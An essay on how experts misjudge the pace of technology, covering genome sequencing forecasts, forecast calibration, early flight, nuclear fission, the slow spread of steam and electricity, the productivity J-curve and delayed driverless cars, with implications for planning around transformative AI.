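# How Experts and the Public Misjudge the Pace of Technological Change, and Why Planning for Transformative AI Lags

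## What it means to misjudge the pace of a technology

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will do and when. Governments rely on forecasts to decide how early to write a law or train inspectors, and companies rely on them to decide what to build. Both now have to make these decisions about artificial intelligence. A popular view is that forecasts nearly always predict slower change than actually occurs. *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, a 2022 essay from Our World in Data, lists this first among the reasons why people struggle to take advanced AI seriously: "it is easy to underestimate the speed at which technology can change the world." This may well be true, but it is hard to check as stated because a technology has more than one speed.

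A forecast can be about at least four things. Capability is what a technology can do under test conditions. Cost is what one unit of it takes to make or buy. Adoption, which economists call diffusion, is the spread of a working technology through firms, households and public bodies. The fourth is the technology's effect on society, such as the lives it saves or the jobs it removes. Genome sequencing, which means reading out a person's DNA, is a good example of how far these can diverge, because one well-placed expert made dated forecasts about most of them.

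### One expert, wrong in both directions

Around the time the first drafts of the human genome appeared, Francis Collins, who ran the US National Human Genome Research Institute, predicted what genomics would achieve in each decade up to 2040. The biotechnology magazine GEN reviewed his predictions twenty years later.

He expected the cost of sequencing to fall far more slowly than it did. He forecast that a complete genome would cost less than $1,000 per person in 2030, but the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. Figures that NHGRI collects from the laboratories it funds confirm that costs fell much sooner than he expected, though not quite as soon as Illumina claimed. A high-quality draft genome cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. GEN's account is the only source for his $1,000 forecast. The slides for his talk *Perspectives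 on the Human Genome Project* (2010) include a list for 2030, but it doesn't mention a price.

Whether a forecast about price was wrong also depends on which costs it counts. *Genome sequencing*, a review from 2013, guessed that the $1,000 genome would never arrive once all costs were included. By that measure, the guess still looks good. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, from November 2025, gives about $200 per genome for a machine run at full capacity and about $3,400 for a clinical test, which includes storing and interpreting the data.

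Forecasts of capability erred in both directions. The Human Genome Project took about 13 years, while its planners had expected 15. Collins expected gene therapy to work for a few conditions by 2010, but its first two US approvals came in 2017 and 2019. GEN calls that "just a little later than he expected", which understates a seven-year miss on a ten-year forecast.

He expected adoption to happen faster than it did. He predicted that by 2020 doctors would test how a patient would respond to a drug before prescribing it. Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN that such testing "remains relatively rare", partly because doctors do not know what to do with the results and partly because insurers do not always pay. Cheaper sequencing does not help with the first problem.

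Collins also expected the medical effects too soon. In 2000 he suggested that a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in 15 or 20 years. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, a viewpoint in a medical journal, noted near the end of that period that the transformation had not come. Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, reviewed a quarter of a century of genomic medicine, mainly in England, and found that the benefits to patients had generally been modest or had reached only small groups.

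Collins had his own explanation for the disappointment. In *Nature*, Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, appealed to a "First Law of Technology": people overestimate the short-term impact of a new technology and underestimate its long-term effects. On medical impact the law may yet come true, since it never says how long the long term is. It is no help with the price of sequencing, which by his own account had dropped about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. There the surprise came early and in the other direction. What a forecast was about did more to decide the direction of his errors than how far ahead he was looking. (This is one man's list, so it can show that such a split happens and no more.)

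### The same split in forecasts about AI

Some standard terms in AI forecasting describe AI's capabilities and others describe its effects, and people often confuse the two. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, measures capability. Human-level AI is also a capability term, although its definition varies between surveys. It can mean AI that matches people at nearly all tasks or at all non-physical work.

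Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who did much to popularize the term, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous. One requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and nobody has said what counts as radical. They point out that people who call AI transformative may mean any of three things: that it will permanently change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; that it will spread through the whole economy, as electricity did; or that it will remake civilization on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition requires the last of these. The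 AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has tried to quantify it as growth in gross world product of 20% to 30% a year.

Our World in Data argues that human-level AI would certainly be transformative, but that transformative AI might arrive without reaching human level. Survey forecasts of when one will arrive are therefore not forecasts of the other. The genome record gives some reason to expect a gap between the two dates, possibly a long one.

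### Gradual trends and sudden breaks

A forecaster can misjudge the pace of a technology by missing a steady trend, or by following the trend and being surprised when it breaks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such a break a discontinuity. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led one to expect, and measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate.

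Sequencing costs show such a break. NHGRI compares them with Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years, and finds that they suddenly began to outpace it in January 2008, when laboratories switched to a new generation of instruments. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the official series, puts the cost of a genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and about $750,000 before the end of 2008. From 2001 to 2006, the cost halved about every 1.8 years. At that pace, the fall from $14 million to $750,000 would have taken seven or eight years, but it took about two. That jump of five or six years is large for anyone planning a laboratory, but small compared with the ten cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) where a single event was worth more than a century of earlier progress.

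The calculation depends on the shape of the curve used to extend the trend. A straight line through the same two early figures would have reached zero cost within a year of 2006, which is absurd, so a curve that falls by a constant percentage is the sensible baseline here. The choice is less clear in other cases, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment to extend past trends.

The same pace puts the $1,000 genome at about 2031, so Collins's date of 2030 roughly matched the trend of the following years until the instruments changed. His forecast was off by 16 years, but it wasn't especially timid. He revised it once the break in the trend was visible. In 2010 he expected the price to fall below $1,000 within three to five years, which was about right.

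### How to test for one-sided error

A forecast can be tested only if it could turn out to be wrong. In 2010 Collins reviewed six predictions he had made for that year and judged that all had come true, with caveats. One was that "many" primary-care doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine, and it is hard to see what would have refuted it.

It is better to ask for a range. The forecaster gives a 10th percentile, a median, and a 90th percentile, with a one in ten chance that the outcome will fall below the 10th percentile and the same chance that it will fall above the 90th. Over many forecasts, one can then check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For yes-or-no events, good calibration means that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time (*Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, 2017). For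 ranges, one outcome in ten should fall above the 90th percentile and half above the median.

In an invented example, two analysts each forecast ten quantities five years ahead. Costs and arrival dates, which are lower when progress is faster, are put on a reversed scale so that a higher number always means faster progress.

| Where the outcome fell | Expected if calibrated | Analyst A | Analyst B |
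|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Between the median and the 90th | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 10th and the median | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Below the 10th percentile | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Both analysts saw four outcomes out of ten above the 90th percentile. If the forecasts were calibrated and independent of one another, the chance of four or more would be

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.013,$$

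or about one in 78. So something is wrong with both sets of forecasts. Someone who looked only at the high misses would conclude that both analysts underestimate progress.

Five outcomes fell above Analyst B's medians and five below, so B's middle guesses don't lean in either direction. But B is overconfident. B's ranges should have contained eight of the ten outcomes, and they contained only two. B should widen the ranges in both directions, and anyone who plans with B's forecasts should prepare for progress that is slower or faster than predicted.

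Of Analyst A's ten outcomes, eight are above the median and none are below the 10th percentile. This is the pattern of underestimation bias, a tendency for outcomes to fall above the middle of the forecasts more often than chance allows. A should move the whole range up. But ten forecasts are only enough to raise a suspicion of bias, and a single famous miss is not enough even for that. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten throws about 5.5% of the time, and if A's ranges were just too narrow on both sides, four misses would all land on the high side one time in sixteen. If sixteen of twenty outcomes were above the median, chance would be a less likely explanation, since a fair coin gives sixteen or more heads in twenty throws only 0.6% of the time.

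For longer records of forecasts, statisticians draw a histogram. They calculate the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome, then plot these probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibrated forecasts produce a flat histogram. Ranges that are too narrow produce a U shape, according to *Forecasting* (2020), and bias usually produces a triangle, with outcomes concentrated towards one end, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022).

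### Famous failures and shared causes

Most arguments about the pace of technology rely on anecdotes instead of a test like this, and people remember wrong predictions because they were wrong. If a thousand perfectly calibrated experts each make one forecast, about a hundred will see the outcome land above their 90th percentile, so a long list of failed forecasts doesn't show that experts are poorly calibrated. People select successful predictions in the same way. The GEN article opens with Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1968 imagined something much like a tablet computer, but doesn't mention how his other predictions fared.

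Careful researchers run into this selection problem too. AI Impacts (2019) began its study of sudden breaks with around ninety suggestions, many of them from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora. It had asked for changes that might have been abrupt, so dividing the ten huge breaks by ninety does not give the share of technologies that jump. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the cases before looking at the results, as a few scored collections of old predictions do. Powered flight, nuclear energy and solar power are well known to forecasters partly because experts got them wrong, so counting such cases cannot show how common the error is, though the cases can still show what sort of error it was.

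The other mistake is to treat misses with a common cause as independent. For example, ten forecasts made in 2005 might each predict the cost of sequencing something different, such as a human, a mouse or a tumour. If new instruments arrive in 2008 and costs fall faster than all ten predicted, a single surprise has caused all ten misses. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that forecasts made on the same date may have correlated errors, which can break the assumptions of a standard statistical test.

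The one-in-78 figure above assumes that the four outcomes are independent. If one event with a one-in-ten chance could raise all four of Analyst A's high outcomes together, then the chance of seeing those four misses is at least one in ten, and they need little further explanation. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of ρ, their average tells us about as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Correlation matters a great deal in AI forecasting contests, because one better model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month.

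### What the cases have to settle

The claim that technology outruns expectations therefore raises three separate questions. Are the errors mostly in one direction, or are the forecast ranges just too narrow? Are the errors about capability, cost, adoption or effect? Who makes them? Specialists may make errors that the public does not, and both may differ from superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments who are usually generalists.

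Genomics is a reason to be careful about blaming late government planning on misjudgments of a technology's pace. Collins predicted that the United States would ban genetic discrimination by 2010. The ban became law in May 2008, the same year that sequencing costs fell faster than forecast, so the bad price forecast did not delay it. Training doctors in genetics went worse. Collins had foreseen the need and named the organisation that would do the work, the National Coalition for Health Professional Education in Genetics, but it ran short of money and closed in 2013.

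## Flight and nuclear energy: expert denial shortly before success

Powered flight and nuclear energy are the two stock examples of technologies that experts called hopeless shortly before someone made them work. Both stories are broadly true, but many of the quotations that go with them are garbled, and the experts usually had better arguments than the retellings suggest. In both cases, we can see fairly precisely where the experts' argument failed.

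### Two pessimists in the summer of 1901

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had nearly doubled the wing area from the year before, to 308 square feet, but the glider still lifted far less than they had calculated from published tables of air pressure. The engineer Octave Chanute, who was watching, assured them that nobody had ever done better, but this didn't console them. Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted then that men would fly one day, "but that it would not be within our lifetime" (quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*).

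Orville remembered the remark as "not within a thousand years", and Time magazine gives a version of that as Wilbur's prediction. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur put the figure at fifty years. The number is therefore unreliable, but every version is far too long, since the brothers flew two years and four months after the remark.

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, made a more systematic case for pessimism about flight in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine. He compared two flying machines of identical shape, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. This favors small machines, so he concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker, and will carry nothing heavier than an insect."

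He thought inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man through the air. He specified that a sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Its density could therefore be at most about two and a half times that of water. Aluminium, which was already on sale, was almost light enough, but a sheet that thin would have been too flexible.

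### October to December 1903

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, led the best-funded American attempt. He had flown unmanned models in 1896. The War Department gave him $50,000 for a full-sized machine, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October 1903, in front of reporters, and it fell into the river.

Two days later the New York Times printed an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its estimate that flight would take one to ten million years was a joke, though people now quote it as a forecast. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve proper flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, and then allowed mathematicians and mechanics a thousand times longer. The editorial's serious point was about the relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials,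 which was also Newcomb's objection.

Expert opinion was more divided than the editorial suggests. The inventor Nikola Tesla (1903) wrote on 8 October that Langley understood aerial navigation better than anyone alive and deserved the money to finish. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine comment from the time, called the newspapers' mockery more regrettable than the crash. Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October. Langley tried again on 8 December and failed.

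On 17 December the Wrights made four flights. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet, according to their 1908 article in The Century. They had invited everyone living within five or six miles, and five people came. *They Wouldn't Believe* estimates that the whole effort cost them less than $2,000 over more than three years, so the most expensive project was a poor guide to the prospects of flight.

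### What Newcomb assumed

The scaling law is correct. If *L* is the length of a machine, *W* its weight and *S* its wing area, then for machines of one shape and construction

$$\frac{W}{S}\propto\frac{L^3}{L^2}=L.$$

The law doesn't rule out large flying machines, because lift also grows with the square of airspeed. A machine with every dimension doubled can stay up by flying about 41% faster, provided that its engine can reach that speed and its frame can bear the load. The law does imply that each design has a maximum size, but calculating it requires figures for lift, structural strength and engine weight, which Newcomb didn't supply. Good figures for lift did not yet exist. The Wrights found that recognized authorities differed by 50% on the simplest measurement, the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it.

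Newcomb knew that speed produces lift. In the longer version of his argument, reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he calculated that a plane ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. He then asked how the pilot would stop. That was a fair question for that machine, but the Wrights built one with about 510 square feet of wing. Their figures for the longest flight, made against a wind of twenty miles an hour, imply that it moved through the air at about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second, and over the sand at about 10 miles an hour.

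Newcomb's more serious mistake was to treat a limit on known materials as a limit on machines made from them. He wanted wings as stiff as a board. The Wrights used two cloth-covered wings, one above the other, and braced them with struts and wires into a light, rigid box, an arrangement that earlier experimenters had worked out. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could escape the scaling law by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb conceded that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout", but carried on as if this did not weaken his argument.

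The Wrights' contributions were also improvements in design and measurement, and none required a new metal or a new force. After the disappointment of 1901, they measured the lift of nearly fifty small wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made almost a thousand glides to test the results and learn control, which they achieved by twisting the wings and moving a rudder. They designed propellers that turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had managed.

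Newcomb's law did apply to Langley's machine. Peter Jakab, a historian of flight, told Air & Space Magazine in *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley had simply scaled up his small models, and that a structure that worked at model size could not hold together at four times the size. Langley himself blamed his launching gear. Newcomb had correctly described why the most famous machine of the day would fail, which must have made his general conclusion look much safer than it was.

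Newcomb also became more doubtful as the evidence turned against him. In an October 1903 article quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. His 1906 book called this only "not impossible". The same chapter contains his most quoted sentence, which describes the case against long-distance flight with known materials and forces as being as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact. By then the Wrights had flown more than twenty miles in one flight. In 1908, *The Limits of Flight*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

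### From "moonshine" to a reactor in nine years

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester about splitting atoms. The next day The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Its account is partly a paraphrase, and other newspapers worded the remark differently, but the substance is not in dispute.

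Rutherford was right about the reactions then known. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had fired protons at lithium. Each proton that split a nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), far more than the proton's own quarter of an MeV. But only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so the experimenters put in around 250 million MeV for every 17 MeV released. Protons carry a positive charge, so nuclei repel them, and most lose their energy to electrons on the way.

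He left out the possibility of a reaction that keeps itself going. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in the same laboratory in 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. That alone was not enough, because physicists had to make their neutrons with beams or rays of charged particles, at the same terrible efficiency. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, supplied the missing step. By his own later account he read the report in The Times, was annoyed by it, and realized while crossing a street that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two would start a chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, then after *n* rounds there are

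$$N_n=N_0k^n.$$

With *k* = 2, one neutron becomes more than 10²⁴ after eighty rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would sustain one.

That same year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and released about 200 MeV.

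Szilard had nearly given up by then. His preferred candidates had failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer any need to keep his patent, as Richard Rhodes describes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper within days of that letter. A month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard the letter. Like Wilbur Wright, he was most discouraged when he was close to success, and he knew more about the idea than anyone dismissing it.

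When news of fission spread, nobody knew whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In his reminiscences, Szilard says that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in early 1939 and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Within a couple of months, teams in New York and Paris had found more than one new neutron per fission. Fermi ran the first reactor, which produced about half a watt, in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

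One outcome can't show that Fermi's ten per cent was a bad forecast. Fermi's estimate was much more useful than Rutherford's "moonshine", because a government that heard ten per cent could reasonably decide to pay for the experiment. Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin reports in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What Did Rutherford Really Mean?* (2011) that Rutherford had privately advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

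### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke considered Newcomb's mistake a failure of nerve and Rutherford's a failure of imagination.

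Newcomb's error was partly a failure of nerve, since flight needed no new physics and he refused to draw the obvious conclusion from Bell's objection. But he didn't have all the relevant facts, which the Wrights only began to measure properly after his first article appeared. He also showed some imagination, allowing for undiscovered metals and speculating in both versions of his argument about controlling gravity. He failed to imagine that ordinary engineering could achieve flight through a better arrangement of wood, wire and cloth.

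Rutherford fits better. Nobody in 1933 knew about fission, and it could have turned out that no element gave off enough neutrons. Yet Szilard, who had the same facts, read Rutherford's speech and saw what kind of discovery would prove it wrong. A forecaster can also name the missing fact in advance and ask how likely somebody is to find it. The distinction is less useful in advance, because in 1933 nobody knew how to produce a chain reaction or build a perpetual motion machine. People call Rutherford's remark a failure of imagination because somebody later found the missing fact.

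### Too cheap to meter

Once reactors worked, some predictions erred by being too optimistic instead. On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The quotation is genuine, but people still argue about what he meant. Some defenders say he was thinking of fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found no evidence for that in Strauss's papers.

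The promise was doubtful even then. Free uranium would not have made electricity free, because most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and customers also have to pay for the wires. Some specialists had already raised doubts about cost, including C. Guy Suits, the research director of General Electric, who in the early 1950s described atomic power as an exceptionally costly way to get energy that ordinary fuels supplied more cheaply.

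Forecasts of adoption went wrong on a larger scale. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, about ten times the actual figure. Within forty years, prominent people had underestimated what nuclear physics could do and then badly overestimated how cheap and common nuclear power would become. Newcomb, by contrast, underestimated the use of aircraft, thinking that a flying machine would never carry more than its owner.

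### What happens when someone scores the whole list

Famous failures like these can't show how often experts are wrong, but a few researchers have scored every item in lists of old predictions.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. It included pocket telephones and the pervasive use of computers in business, but also programmed dreams, months-long human hibernation and artificial moons to light the ground at night. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the predictions. The panel found about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends. The cost of computing had been falling for decades, so forecasters could do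 well by assuming it would continue to fall, while hibernation had no comparable trend to extend.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a broader sample of several hundred forecasts from government, industry and other publications, and compared the predicted dates with the real ones. Fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert judgment was best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

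This is the most direct evidence against the idea that technology always arrives sooner than forecast. But a count of misses based on forecast and actual dates leaves out some of the most over-optimistic forecasts, because the events they predicted still haven't happened. With those forecasts included, the errors lean towards expecting things too soon, if they lean either way.

The verdict also depends on who is scoring. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. They marked each prediction right, wrong or unclear, and rated how hard it had been to make. The hit rates ranged from roughly a third to a half, with Asimov doing best and Heinlein worst. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that although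 many of the predictions were casual and some were hard, the writers got enough right that long-range forecasting doesn't look worthless.

The software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). Luu thought that such exercises give vague predictions too much credit, and scored a different group of well-known futurists by what they had claimed. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, scored about 7%. Kurzweil had given his own predictions for 2009 a score of 86%. Even allowing for differences between the two lists, most of that gap must come from what each scorer counted as a hit. The futurists who did better in Luu's scoring tended to know one field in detail or to make cautious claims.

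Most of the misses in these collections came from expecting too much too soon. Heinlein expected the end of cancer and the common cold by 2000, and Clarke expected people to be colonizing planets by about the same date. The way these lists are made nearly guarantees this pattern. A list of expected advances can be wrong only when something on it fails to arrive, and it leaves out the inventions that nobody expected. A list of famous denials has the opposite bias, since it includes only people who were too pessimistic. Of these collections, only the one by Fye and colleagues comes close to a fair test of whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it found no tendency either way.

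### How often trends break suddenly

A forecaster who extends a trend, an approach Albright's results support, can miss sudden breaks. AI Impacts found its ten century-sized breaks by searching nearly forty technological trends, some going back centuries or more. Each of the ten had to be robust, meaning that the result held under other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend. The search also found 53 breaks that were smaller or less certain.

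AI Impacts looked for advances likely to show sudden breaks in progress, but most of those it examined produced nothing close to a hundred-year jump. In the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976, for example, it found only one jump of more than ten years, when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a record in 1956 that was about 19 years ahead of the trend. The Wrights' achievement surprised nearly everyone, but aircraft speeds then rose at a fairly regular pace.

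Nuclear weapons are on the list of ten. The first bombs increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were an advance in cost.

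## Steam, electricity and driverless cars: working technology that spread slowly

Working machines eventually proved Newcomb and Rutherford wrong. But a working machine does little for an economy until people reorganize their work around it, and forecasters misjudge that stage too. Many of the best-known errors at this stage instead come from people who have seen the machine work and expect its effects too soon, though the founders of economics are a large exception.

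### Economists in the early industrial revolution

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo lived in Britain during the early industrial revolution, and none of them expected growth to continue indefinitely. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine. He supposed that a country would eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then be low. Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would push farming onto poorer land, raising rents and food prices until profits were too low to justify further investment.

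They had little reason to think otherwise, because the growth around them was very slow. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to affect overall growth much. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Crafts estimated that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830, compared with about 0.4 points in the 1850s and 1860s.

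If output per head grew by half a percent a year, towards the upper end of modern estimates for the period, it would take 139 years to double and would rise by about 22% over a forty-year working life. A few bad harvests or a war with France could easily hide that. Smith died in 1790 and Ricardo in 1823, before steam made a measurable difference. They underestimated steam's long-run effects because it was spreading slowly.

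### How American factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990). The motors' share of factory power was about a quarter in 1909 (Warren Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983), just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

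These figures lie close to an S-shaped curve. If *p* is the electric share, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\approx e^{0.15(t-1919)},$$

where *t* is the year. The ratio of electric to other power grew by about 15% a year both before and after 1919. Productivity did not rise nearly so smoothly. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

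The layout of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. A large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor still had the shaft, the belts and a building designed around them, and so gained little beyond some savings on fuel. Many owners later moved to what engineers called group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a set of related machines. Often they added motors to the equipment they already had. Going further meant scrapping a factory that still worked, which was unprofitable.

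The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory instead of along a shaft. They could build on one floor, with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright found that the capital needed per unit of output fell in fifteen of seventeen industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all seventeen between 1899 and 1909.

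Electrification was only one cause of the productivity gains in factories. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because political changes freed the utilities from regulation by town governments. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages in industry rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices within a decade. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as the new factory layouts became affordable. David and Wright argue that these changes reinforced one another.

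Britain electrified its factories faster than the United States had, because it could copy American methods instead of repeating forty years of experiment. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after the United States had worked out how to run an electric factory, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. But British manufacturing productivity rose by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, so faster adoption did not bring a boom like the American one.

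### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His observation became known as the productivity paradox. David responded by pointing to the history of electricity. He suggested that an observer in 1900 might have said the same of the dynamo, which generates electric current.

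The comparison slightly overstates how common the dynamo was in 1900, but the computer was not everywhere in 1987 either. Computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. That small share explains much of the paradox. American labour productivity eventually grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the two decades before, and then its growth slowed again.

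Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a second explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, also have to retrain staff and redesign their work. National statistics count the cost of this effort but mostly do not count the result as an investment. For example, a firm has a hundred workers who each make one unit. It moves ten of them to redesigning the factory for a year, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all hundred workers go back to production and make 110 units, so measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the firm makes only 10% more than at the start. Roughly,

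$$g_{\text{measured}}\approx g_{\text{true}}-s_I\,g_I+s_U\,g_U,$$

where *g* stands for a growth rate, *I* for the uncounted investment, *U* for the stock of uncounted know-how that it builds up, and the *s* terms for their weights in the economy. Statistics understate productivity growth while firms are rapidly increasing their hidden investment, and overstate it later, when the accumulated know-how pays off. The measured path dips and then rises like a letter J. After adjusting for hidden investment connected with computers and software, the three economists put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official figures.

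The J-curve can easily become an excuse for a technology that will never raise productivity, because such a technology also produces a dip in productivity. Anyone who cites the J-curve as evidence that AI is about to raise productivity has to show that firms are making the hidden investments and that earlier adopters have started to benefit.

### The driverless cars of 2020

Carmakers and technology companies made confident promises about driverless cars in the mid-2010s. In December 2015 Elon Musk told Fortune that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi app Lyft, wrote the same year that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

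By September 2026, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg estimates that add up to just over 3,600 cars. In California, its busiest state by these estimates, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

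Waymo itself had expected more. In 2018 it announced it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day.

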